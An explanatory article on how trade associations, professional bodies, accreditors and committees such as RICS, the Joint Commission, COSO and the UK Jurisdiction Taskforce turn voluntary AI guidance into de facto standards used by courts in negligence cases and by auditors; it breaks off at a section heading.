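# How industry associations and practitioner committees become de facto AI standard setters

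## Who writes AI guidance for a profession, and what kinds of document are there?

Trade associations, professional bodies, hospital accreditors and committees of practitioners write much of the guidance on how firms and professionals should use artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a mid-sized American bank uses an AI model to screen loan applications, and its auditor asks how the bank's checks on the model compare with a list of 230 control objectives that an industry group drew up with the US Treasury. The bank did not help write the list and is not legally required to follow it, but it still has to answer the auditor.

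Guidance here means a document that describes how to do something but is not legally binding. It becomes a de facto standard once people must in practice meet it or explain why they did not, even though the law has not changed. The baseline is the minimum that auditors, insurers, courts or clients expect of a competent firm or professional. A control is a specific check or procedure meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as a rule that a loan officer reviews every refusal.

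### The authors and their hold on members

An industry association's members are firms, and it acts for their sector. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and their trade associations, publishes the list in the example above, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. Such an association has little formal power over its members, so a bank that dislikes the framework can ignore it. But more than 100 financial institutions took part in the work, according to *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A bank that ignores the framework therefore knows that many of its competitors helped to shape it.

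Professional bodies set conduct rules for their members, who are individual practitioners, and may discipline those who break them. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value, measure and inspect land and buildings, issued a global standard on AI in September 2025. Pullinger and Rowlands (2025) wrote the standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, with a practitioner committee, a working group of people from the field. Six of the committee's eight members were chartered surveyors, and the others were a barrister and a specialist in AI policy. RICS can enforce its rules by expelling members, who then lose the right to use the title of chartered surveyor.

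An accreditor inspects organisations and certifies that they meet its requirements. The largest in American healthcare is the Joint Commission, founded in 1951, which evaluates more than 23,000 organisations. Hospitals have a strong reason to keep its accreditation because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts it as proof that they meet the conditions for payment. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, and the two published guidance for hospitals that September. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without risking its accreditation.

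Some AI guidance comes from groups that have no members to command and cannot punish anyone. Five accounting and finance organisations formed the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) in 1985 to sponsor an inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting, and the committee continued after the inquiry ended. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants is one of the five, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI*. In February 2026 COSO published guidance on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. A more temporary group, the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, wrote the bank framework. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes it as a partnership between a Treasury committee and a non-profit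 council for the financial sector. These groups depend on the standing of the organisations behind them, and on whether auditors and regulators find the text useful.

Formal standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are made up of national standards bodies, whose experts draft and vote on texts in permanent committees. Their main AI standard for organisations is ISO/IEC 42001. Neither has authority over companies that use AI, so a company follows the standard by choice or because a customer makes it a condition of a contract.

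### Which documents bind, and whom

Legislatures make laws, such as the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), and the state can punish breaches. Under RICS's own standard, members follow legislation where it conflicts with a RICS rule, record the conflict and report it to RICS.

Regulators also issue documents that are not legally binding. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" after an executive order that September. The framework has sixteen components, including vendor risk, testing and internal audit, and mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do (OCC, 2026). Lawyers at Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), conclude that it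 creates no enforceable standard and no new expectations for banks, but does show what examiners may consider.

A mandatory professional rule binds people because they joined the body that made it. In RICS standards, "must" marks something every member has to do, while "should" marks recommended best practice, though RICS accepts that a member may reach the same or a better outcome by another method. RICS also publishes practice information, such as checklists and toolkits, which is not mandatory. In disciplinary cases, RICS takes its professional standards into account when it decides whether a member acted with reasonable competence, and it predicts that a judge is "likely" to do the same. In the United Kingdom a person can work as a surveyor without belonging to RICS, and for that person the standards are only guidance.

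Nobody loses a licence or a title for ignoring a voluntary framework, but some voluntary texts carry more authority than others from the same author. The accounting firm KPMG makes this point about COSO in *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (KPMG, 2026). COSO's 2013 framework on internal control, the checks by which a company keeps its operations and accounts reliable, went through a formal process intended to settle authoritative expectations. The 2026 text on generative AI did not, which readers could easily miss because both carry COSO's name. KPMG treats the 2026 text as help in applying the older framework, to be adapted to each company's circumstances, and warns that it does not contain a complete set of risks or controls.

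In a certification scheme, an outside body checks an organisation against written criteria and issues a certificate if it passes. The Joint Commission now runs such a scheme for the use of AI in healthcare. Any healthcare organisation may apply, including those that the Joint Commission does not accredit, as Fierce Healthcare reports in *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not any particular product. Taking part is voluntary, but a scheme of this kind lets patients, insurers and business partners distinguish certified organisations from others without reading the criteria.

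### Two general documents that others borrow from

Many sector texts start from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023 after a request for information, several public drafts and a series of workshops. NIST does not set rules for companies, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as intended for voluntary use. NIST also does not run a certification scheme for it.

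The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the bank in the opening example, they would work roughly as follows.

- To govern, the bank decides who answers for the loan model, what policies apply to it and who can stop its use. This function runs through the other three.
- To map, staff write down what the model is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, for instance that it refuses creditworthy applicants from one group more often than from another.
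- To measure, they test for those problems, by comparing error rates between groups of applicants and repeating the tests after the model goes into use.
- To manage, they decide what to do about the results: accept the risk, add a human review, restrict the model to small loans, or withdraw it.

NIST breaks each function into categories and subcategories but leaves users to decide how much risk is acceptable. That makes the framework easy to adapt to any sector but hard to test against, since two banks could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Sector bodies add the missing detail. The bank framework, for example, keeps the four functions and puts more detailed controls under each (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from the Joint Commission and CHAI, lists the NIST framework among the texts they reviewed.

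NIST is still changing its AI Risk Management Framework. It added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and published a concept note for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that a revision is in progress. The bodies that adapted the 2023 version will each have to decide whether to adopt the changes.

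ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which means the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation directs its use of AI. A joint committee of ISO and IEC wrote the 51-page standard, which ISO/IEC (2023) published on 18 December 2023 and offers for sale. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services. Like other ISO management standards, it requires an organisation to examine its context, give its leaders defined duties, plan, provide resources, operate the system, evaluate its performance and correct any problems. An independent certification body can then audit the organisation and issue a certificate.

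Such a certificate is evidence that a company has a working system for managing AI. It is much weaker evidence that any one model is accurate or fair, because the auditor examines how the company manages its models and may never test one. The certificate also does not settle legal questions. Ireland issued the text as a European standard in April 2026, but according to the sales listing for that edition, ISO/IEC (2026), a standard gives a presumption of conformity with EU legislation only if the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

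Drafters often use both ISO and NIST documents. The accounting firm KPMG lists ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's work among the reference texts of the bank framework, along with the EU AI Act and US bank regulators' older guidance on models. Bank staff who have never read the ISO standard may therefore encounter some of its ideas in a document from their own industry.

The table gives the main AI documents in order of date.

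| Document | Author | Date | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | January 2023 | Any organisation that designs, develops or uses AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC | December 2023 | Any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services |
| Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice | Pullinger and Rowlands, for RICS | September 2025 | RICS members and the firms RICS regulates |
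| The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare | Joint Commission and CHAI | September 2025 | Hospitals and other healthcare organisations |
| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group | Early 2026 | Banks and other financial firms |
| Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI | COSO | February 2026 | Boards, internal auditors, external auditors |
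| Supervisory framework on super intelligence | OCC | November 2026 | OCC bank examiners |

### From text to baseline

Professional guidance on AI usually begins with a request from the people it is for. Healthcare organisations asked the Joint Commission for help with AI. It then called a meeting of industry groups in September 2024, surveyed the hospitals it accredits and read what others had already written. At this stage, the guidance matters mainly to those who wanted it.

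People outside the group then need a benchmark. An auditor has to compare a firm's practice with a written document, an insurer has to price a risk it cannot watch from day to day, and a judge has to decide what a careful practitioner would have done. They seldom know more about how a field uses AI day to day than the practitioners who drafted the guidance, and they would have to defend any criteria they wrote themselves, so they use the existing document. A firm that did something different then has to explain why.

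Having to explain is a lighter duty than having to comply. The bank in the example may have a good explanation, because the framework sorts its control objectives by how far an institution has adopted AI, so a bank with one modest tool need not apply all 230. But the bank did not have to give any explanation until the auditor started using the list.

For AI, much of the evidence for the outsider's role in this consists of forecasts by lawyers and accountants. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, expect that accreditors, regulators and professional associations may come to look for alignment with the hospital guidance, and that hospitals will ask AI suppliers about their testing for bias. Lowenstein Sandler writes that state regulators look to texts like the bank framework to learn what good practice is. EisnerAmper (2026),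 an accounting firm, predicts that external auditors will increasingly refer to COSO's text on generative AI, which KPMG is careful to call only guidance. All these firms sell compliance advice, which is a reason to discount their forecasts a little, but they also talk regularly to auditors and regulators in their work.

There is firmer evidence that guidance is becoming easier to check. The Joint Commission and CHAI called their 2025 guidance an initial, high-level document. CHAI followed it with detailed playbooks that include baseline controls, and days later the Joint Commission opened its certification scheme, which the playbooks help hospitals prepare for. Outsiders could do little with the general principles of 2025, but an auditor or insurer can now ask a hospital about each control, whether or not it has applied for certification.

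The RICS AI standard for surveyors took effect on 9 March 2026. The next day the law firm CMS published *RICS introduces mandatory AI standard for surveyors* (CMS, 2026), a note for professional indemnity insurers, who pay when a surveyor loses a negligence claim, and for their clients. RICS has no authority over insurers, who can use its standard however they like.

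## How does voluntary guidance become evidence of negligence in court?

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone else. When a client sues a surveyor or a patient sues a hospital, the judge has to decide how much care was reasonable. For most professional work, no statute sets that standard, so the judge decides from the evidence in each case, which often includes voluntary guidance.

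### The point at which guidance comes in

A claimant in England has to prove four things, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's commentary. Suppose a hospital radiologist reports a scan as clear and misses a tumour. The patient first has to show that the radiologist owed them a duty of care, which is seldom in doubt between doctor and patient and does not depend on whether the radiologist used AI. Second, the patient has to show that the radiologist breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of care a court requires. Third, they have to show causation, meaning that their health would have been better without the breach. Finally, the harm has to have been sufficiently foreseeable.

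Guidance matters mostly when the judge considers breach. Judges are not trained in radiology, so each side calls expert witnesses who practise in the field to give evidence on what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. The experts often disagree, and the judge can compare their evidence with a professional body's guidance. That guidance was written before the dispute began, by people with no interest in its outcome.

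CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging* describes an example of this comparison in a radiology case that did not involve AI. The claim, *KJY v University College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust*, concerned hip dysplasia, an abnormality of the hip joint, on a patient's X-rays. One expert testified that he was "not really concerned" about missing a subtle case. His view conflicted with the evidence of the radiologists who had reported the X-rays and with their profession's published guidance. The judge rejected his opinion on how severe the abnormality had to be before a radiologist should spot it, and held that any suggestion that radiologists need not review the whole image was wrong. Experts in other fields also use guidance this way. In a 2013 Oklahoma trial over Toyota's engine software, one compared the code with the car industry's coding guidelines.

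English judges have dealt with clinical guidelines for decades, and in 2022 Judge Tindal summarised the principles in *O'Brien v Guy's and St Thomas'*, a claim over the antibiotic gentamicin. The hospital had several guidelines for patients with kidney problems, including one only for critical care, and national guidance covered the same drug. According to his summary, as reported in *Departing from guidelines and balancing of risks in different medical settings* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2023), even national guidelines do not replace expert evidence, though they may inform it, or clinical judgment in individual cases. A doctor who departs from them is not necessarily negligent, even at first sight, but will probably have to explain why. Following them may be inconsistent with negligence.

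How well a clinician must justify departing from a guideline depends partly on how firmly the guideline is worded, according to Deka Chambers' *All things NICE* (2023), an article on the guidelines of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England. In *Price v Cwm Taf* (2019), a patient complained that a second keyhole operation on a knee was contrary to NICE guidance. The guidance included a statement that it did not override clinicians' individual responsibility, and the judge accepted the departure. Badly drafted guidance carries less weight. Hempsons' *Sanderson v Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust* explains that the guidelines in that 2020 case, on monitoring a baby's heartbeat during labour, contradicted one another. The judge found that the clinician had applied them reasonably.

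A hospital's own rules can also conflict with national ones, as happened in the 2026 High Court case *LXLP v St George's University Hospitals*. Coates-Walker (2026) concludes from the case that lawyers should examine expert evidence critically and be careful not to treat medical guidance as decisive. The same conflict could easily arise over AI, because many hospitals and firms write their own AI policies on top of their profession's guidance. A firm that copies an ambitious text into its own policy and then does less gives a claimant a second document to use against it.

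### How far can a trade or profession set its own standard?

Guidance usually records what the better practitioners in a field already do, or what they think everyone should do. Its weight in court therefore depends on how far judges let a field define reasonable care for itself.

The best-known American case on this question is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, partly because of a weather forecast. The wind rose to a gale the next day, and the last barge in each tow later sank. An evening broadcast had predicted worse weather than the morning one, but neither tug received it because the only radios on board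 were the masters' own and did not work. Only one shipping line on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had done what nearly everyone did.

Judge Learned Hand did not accept this. He agreed that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A suitable radio cost little, was reasonably reliable, and warned of dangers the crew could learn about in no other way. Lawyers often quote his words as a rule that custom, meaning what members of a trade ordinarily do, is no defence, but Hand decided the case on a narrower ground. He found that the tug owners had no settled custom about radios, because some had them and some did not, and concluded that those who thought them necessary were right "and the others too slack".

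Both parts of Hand's reasoning matter for AI guidance. Suppose an industry association recommends that banks test a loan model before launch but not afterwards, and a model goes wrong in its second year. Even if the bank proves that it did everything its industry recommended, a judge who follows Hand can find it careless if later tests were cheap, reliable and clearly useful. Guidance can also count against a firm whose competitors mostly ignore it, because a published recommendation shows that some people in the trade thought the precaution necessary and knew how to take it.

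English judges defer much more to professional opinion. In 1954 John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use them. Mr Justice McNair told the jury in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice which a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The hospital won. The entry *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* in isurv, a reference service for surveyors, describes this as the widely accepted test for professional negligence in every field. The UK Supreme Court applied it in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) to decide which alternative treatments a doctor has to discuss with a patient.

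The House of Lords added a limit in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a child who suffered brain damage after a hospital doctor failed to attend him. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge may reject a body of professional opinion that is "not capable of withstanding logical analysis". But he also wrote, in a passage quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, that it would "very seldom be right" for a judge to call a competent expert's view unreasonable.

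In England, then, professional guidance on AI should help defendants more than it would under Hand's approach. A surveyor who has followed the surveyors' standard can point to a committee of colleagues as the responsible body of opinion, and one who has ignored it can still win by finding credible experts who would have done the same. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, two lawyers at Hogan Lovells, warn in *The evolving standard* that guidance is still "not a complete safe harbour", since following it will not automatically defeat a claim, and that falling short of it may point towards a breach. A judge could use *Bolitho* to disregard guidance that let members send clients AI-written reports without reading them.

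Another reason to expect AI guidance to carry weight is that few professionals have used generative AI for more than three or four years. In an established field, the defence can call experts who have used a different method for twenty years. Where practice has not settled, a committee's text may be the best available evidence of what any responsible group of practitioners accepts, and an expert who disagrees with it will have little experience to support a different view.

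### The UK taskforce's account of AI negligence

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which explains in 130 pages how the private law of England and Wales deals with accidental harm from AI. The taskforce is close to being a practitioner committee. LawtechUK, which created it, lists six barristers as the statement's drafters, along with a group of eight experts. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, is the chair. One of the experts, a solicitor, describes the taskforce as "industry-led" in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, his summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. A public consultation ran for a month from 14 January 2026, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

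The Statement does not bind judges. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that it "is not intended to be legal advice", in its drafters' words, though the firm expects it to shape judges' thinking. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* repeats the taskforce's claim that English judges have "adopted directly" its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The claim is true at least for cryptoassets. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), Mr Justice Bryan adopted the taskforce's analysis when he treated bitcoin as property in a case about a ransom paid by an insurer. That was a question of legal classification, which a committee can answer for all cases at once. Whether a professional took reasonable care depends on the facts of each case, so a judge who adopted the entire AI Statement would still have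 to decide that question from the evidence.

For professionals, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Statement starts from *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which explains what the Statement means for claims against doctors, the court will need expert evidence on what a reasonable professional should have done in the task at hand. Any applicable regulatory guidelines will form part of that assessment. The Statement calls the question "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". It describes industry guidance and expert evidence together as a "useful yardstick", a phrase quoted in Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026).

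They also give examples of how a professional might use AI negligently:

- failing to investigate a system before using it for clients, especially if it is new or its supplier is untested;
- not understanding, at least in broad terms, how it works;
- not telling the client about it;
- putting confidential information into an insecure system;
- not making sure that someone has tested it enough for the task;
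- failing to oversee its output.

Most professional guidance on AI covers the same subjects, usually in more detail. The drafters do not specify how much testing is enough or how closely a person has to check an output, so a claimant's lawyer who needs a precise answer will look in the guidance.

The taskforce attracted more attention by writing that professionals may be negligent for failing to use AI. The drafters reason that the test for whether a professional should have used AI is the same as for any other tool. The answer depends on "professional bodies' regulations and/or guidance (if any)" and on expert evidence about what competent colleagues do. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the Statement's three examples. In the first, a solicitor does not advise a client to consider AI for reviewing a very large number of documents. In the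 second, an auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among so many similar transactions that people could not check them one by one. In the third, a radiologist does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at identifying cancerous tumours and available at reasonable cost.

In the radiologist example, the patient's lawyers would probably look for guidance from a professional body that recommended the tool or similar ones, because a clear recommendation is good evidence that competent radiologists use them. The hospital would probably call radiologists to testify that they and many colleagues still read such scans unaided. Under *Bolam*, their evidence would normally defeat the claim. The patient would then have to persuade the judge, under *Bolitho*, that there was no logical reason to leave the tool unused. The taskforce's assumptions about accuracy and price remove the two most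 obvious reasons, and are close to the facts that Hand stressed about the tugs' radios. The hospital would still have a reason if the tool raised many false alarms or if nobody had tested it on the hospital's own patients.

If the judge found a breach, the patient would still have to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. An expert could run the stored scan through the tool, and the taskforce expects such experiments to fill some gaps in the evidence. But Clyde & Co's lawyers say it may be hard to reproduce what the AI would have generated at the time. Even a successful test would show only that the tool would have flagged the tumour. Suppose earlier treatment would have raised the patient's chance of survival from 30 to 45 per cent. Since *Gregg v Scott* (2005), English courts have treated such a patient as more likely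 than not to have died anyway, so the claim fails. Committees usually recommend a tool because it improves results on average, which can establish a breach without showing that the tool would have changed the result for a particular patient.

Missing records can help the claimant, because English judges may view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically where the defendant's own breach has made something hard to prove. As Mandagere explains, the taskforce suggests that judges might do so where a professional ought to have recorded a decision about whether an AI output was reliable. To determine whether the professional ought to have recorded it, lawyers are again likely to consult the profession's guidance first.

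Guidance protects a hospital less than it protects an individual doctor. If a radiologist reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong, the claim against the radiologist fails. But the hospital trust has a non-delegable duty to its patients, so it remains responsible for the care it has undertaken to provide even when someone else supplies part of it. As A&O Shearman reads the Statement, a trust could be liable for a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

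Several lawyers have questioned the idea that not using AI could be negligent. Those at A&O Shearman ask why professionals should not be left to choose between several adequate tools. They think the radiologist example suggests liability only where the tool would have made a major difference, but concede that the taskforce's other examples involve smaller differences. Jonathan Goldsmith, a member of the Law Society's council writing in a personal capacity, objects that the radiologist example counts the purchase price as the tool's only drawback. He would add the loss of skills among junior professionals, environmental damage and dependence on foreign suppliers, and he wants the profession to debate whether a solicitor may lawfully refuse to use AI on such grounds. If the people who write a profession's guidance accepted these as good reasons for refusing a tool, a professional who refused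 it could cite a responsible body of opinion.

The academic debate over medicine also concerns what doctors can know about an AI tool. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz distinguishes transparency before a tool goes into use from the ability to interpret its output afterwards, and uses both to determine when clinicians may, must or must not rely on it. Under this approach, doctors do not have a duty to use a tool merely because it outperforms them in trials.

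### How often guidelines decide American malpractice claims

Despite Hand's judgment, American courts traditionally let doctors set their own standard of care by asking only whether a doctor had followed customary practice. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, approved a restatement of medical malpractice law. Restatements summarise case law and are not legislation, but state judges often adopt their rules, so they are another kind of privately written text that can acquire legal force. The new restatement defines reasonable care by what similar providers regard as competent in the circumstances, which resembles *Bolam*. It also allows a jury to find that a customary practice was not good enough, which brings medicine closer to *The T.J. Hooper*. Either side may use practice guidelines as evidence of competent care, but neither following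 nor departing from them is conclusive.

Hyams and colleagues (1995) reviewed 259 malpractice claims from two insurers and found that guidelines played a part in 17 of them, or less than 7 per cent. The guideline was used as evidence against the doctor in 12 of those claims and for the defence in four. The sample is small and comes from a period when doctors had far fewer guidelines, so the rate may well be higher now. A likely reason for the imbalance is that an injured patient's lawyer looks for departures from guidance, while a patient whose doctor followed it may never find a lawyer to take the case, which then never appears among the claims.

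Kachalia and colleagues (2014) estimated how 266 medical negligence claims in Oregon from 2002 to 2009 would have ended if the state had had a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects anyone who has followed a named standard. The result would have changed in about 1 per cent of them. The researchers concluded that the larger benefit might come from encouraging doctors to follow guidelines and so injure fewer patients.

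Both studies concern guidelines on treating patients, such as when to order a test. Most AI guidance is about how an organisation chooses, tests and supervises its tools. Nearly every negligence claim involving AI raises the question of testing or supervision, so this guidance would probably apply to a larger share of an organisation's AI claims than a guideline on one illness applies to a hospital's ordinary claims. Nobody can measure this until there are enough AI claims to count.

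### Statutes that reward following a framework

Legislators can give voluntary guidance more force than a judge would, as Ohio did for cybersecurity in 2018. A business there that follows a recognised security framework, such as those of NIST or ISO, has a defence if customers sue it for negligence over a data breach. Businesses may still ignore the frameworks, but they lose the defence if they do.

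Texas applies a similar idea to AI in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The act prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging self-harm. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. The act refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change what the defence requires by revising the profile.

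The protection is narrow because only the state attorney general can enforce the act, which gives injured people no right to sue. If a patient or borrower sues a Texas company for negligence, ordinary negligence law applies, and compliance with NIST's framework is evidence of care but not conclusive.

Colorado's AI act went further. As passed in May 2024, it required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation while following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. As in Texas, only the attorney general could bring a case. Legislators later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 while they and the affected companies argued over its terms, so no company had been able to use Colorado's defence when Texas's took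 effect.

### What judges have decided about AI so far

Courts have commented most on guidance for lawyers. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), two senior English judges heard two cases together in which lawyers had cited nonexistent court decisions. In one, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. The judges reviewed the AI guidance that lawyers' regulators and professional bodies had already published, which warned of this risk. They decided against contempt proceedings and referred the lawyers to their regulators. They also concluded that guidance alone was not enough to stop the misuse of AI, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

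*Ayinde* was about lawyers' duties to the court, so it does not settle how a judge would use the same guidance if a client sued for negligence. After the ruling, though, a lawyer can no longer plausibly argue in defence that nobody in the profession knew that AI invents cases. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell read *Ayinde* alongside *Elden v HMRC* (2026), where a tax tribunal held that the person who relies on AI is responsible for the accuracy of the result. They argue that the point should apply beyond lawyers.

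In *Gormsen v Meta* (2025), a dispute over how a company should search its documents, the Competition Appeal Tribunal came closer to the question of not using AI. It left the method to the supervising solicitor and did not require a particular tool, but it recognised that advances in review technology can affect what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert* reports a forecast by Caroline Hearn, a lawyer at the firm, that clients may bring claims against professionals who fail to use AI for this work or use it badly.

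There is much less to report in medicine, finance and engineering. The law firms that analysed the Legal Statement in the summer of 2026 cite no decided negligence claim against a doctor, a bank or an engineer that depended on guidance about AI. Vos wrote in his foreword to the Statement that few cases on liability for AI had yet reached the courts.

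## How does a voluntary text become what auditors test?

Auditors examine organisations every year whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas few disputes over AI have reached a judge. An auditor compares what an organisation does with written audit criteria and reports the result to people who cannot check for themselves, such as shareholders, customers or regulators. Most criteria that an auditor could now apply to AI began as voluntary texts.

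### Why auditors need criteria

Suppose a bank asks an accounting firm whether the bank's controls over a loan model are adequate. One auditor at the firm may think that testing the model's accuracy once a year is enough, while another would insist on every month. Someone who reads only the word "adequate" in the report cannot tell which view it reflects. The firm therefore has to name a set of criteria and give its opinion on whether the bank meets them.

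US attestation standards, which govern accountants' reports on matters other than financial statements, allow accountants to accept an engagement only if suitable criteria exist and the report's readers can consult them. Criteria are suitable if they are relevant and objective, different people would measure against them in much the same way, and they leave out nothing that would change the conclusion. An instruction to use AI responsibly fails this test, but a rule that two people must approve every change to a model's settings passes because an auditor can pick 25 changes and check each for two approvals.

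The standards allow a client to write its own criteria, but readers would then wonder whether the client chose criteria it was sure to pass. A published text from a respected body avoids that suspicion, so auditors usually look for one.

The first usable text has a large advantage over later ones. Once a few auditors adopt it, companies arrange their controls and records under its headings, software suppliers build those headings into their products, and trainers teach them to new staff. A better text that appears five years later has to be worth redoing all this work. Readers of audit reports also want to compare companies, which is much easier when auditors use the same criteria. But an early text must also be specific enough to test against, and NIST's AI framework, which came before most sector guidance, is too general.

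### How a private committee's framework became the usual choice

The clearest precedent is COSO's framework on internal control. In 1987, a commission sponsored by COSO's five accounting and finance organisations reported on fraudulent financial reporting. It recommended that the organisations work out a common account of internal control, a term that managers, accountants and lawyers used in different ways. COSO published *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 1992, and most companies could ignore it for the next ten years. The framework gave a single definition of internal control and divided it into five components: the control environment (an organisation's values, structure and lines of responsibility), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring.

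In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 requires the managers of a public company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year, and requires the outside auditor of a larger company to give an opinion on it. Congress did not specify the criteria, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, addressed them in Rule 13a-15 in 2003. Managers must use "a suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that has followed due process, including distributing the framework widely for public comment.

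The SEC did not name a framework in the rule. Naming COSO's would have incorporated it by reference, making a privately written document part of the law. In the release accompanying the rule, the SEC said that COSO's framework met the test and mentioned Canadian and British guidance as other possibilities. It declined to require any one framework because companies abroad already used others and someone might write a better one.

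Nearly every large American company chose COSO's framework. Their auditors then had to use it too, because the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created to supervise auditors, requires an auditor to use the same framework as the company's managers. If the auditor finds a gap serious enough to count as a material weakness, it must report publicly that the company's internal control is not effective. A company can therefore be publicly faulted for departing from a text that no law obliges it to use.

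COSO owed this success to timing as well as to the quality of its text. When the SEC needed a framework in 2003, COSO's had existed for a decade, had been through public comment and was familiar to American accountants. The Canadian and British texts were newer and came from abroad. COSO has since changed the benchmark without the SEC having to amend its rule. In 2013 COSO revised the framework, keeping the five components and setting out 17 principles beneath them, and it retired the 1992 edition at the end of 2014. Most companies moved to the new edition within a few years.

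### What COSO added for generative AI

The 2013 principles are general enough to apply to any technology. Under Principle 11, an organisation selects and develops general controls over technology, but this gives an auditor little help with a language model whose supplier may update it without notice. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, published on 23 February 2026, explains how each of the 17 principles applies to generative AI. Under Principle 11, a company should control access to its prompts and model settings and record changes to them, as it would for any other important software. Under Principle 8, on fraud, it should consider deepfakes and fabricated records. Under Principle 9, on significant change, it should reassess a tool's risks before a new model or data source affects its operations.

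Auditors need this help because generative AI undermines one of their usual shortcuts. A conventional program gives the same output for the same input, so an auditor can test it once for each kind of transaction and then check that nobody has altered it. A generative model may give different answers to the same question, and its answers can be, in COSO's words, "confidently wrong". COSO recommends treating each output as a claim that someone has to validate. Auditors therefore have to test larger samples and ask which version of the model produced them.

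The guidance also sorts tools by what they do, since product names change too quickly to be useful. There are eight capability types:

1. extracting data from documents and other sources;
2. cleaning and combining data;
3. processing transactions and reconciling accounts;
4. running workflows of several steps with little human input;
5. producing forecasts, judgments and draft analyses;
6. monitoring activity for anomalies;
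7. finding and summarising information;
8. working with people through chat.

An appendix profiles each type, listing typical risks, controls under each of the five components, metrics, and the records that would show a control exists and works. One tool often has several capabilities, and KPMG warns that a company that considers only one may miss risks, including those that arise when information passes from one step to the next.

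### From risk to control to evidence

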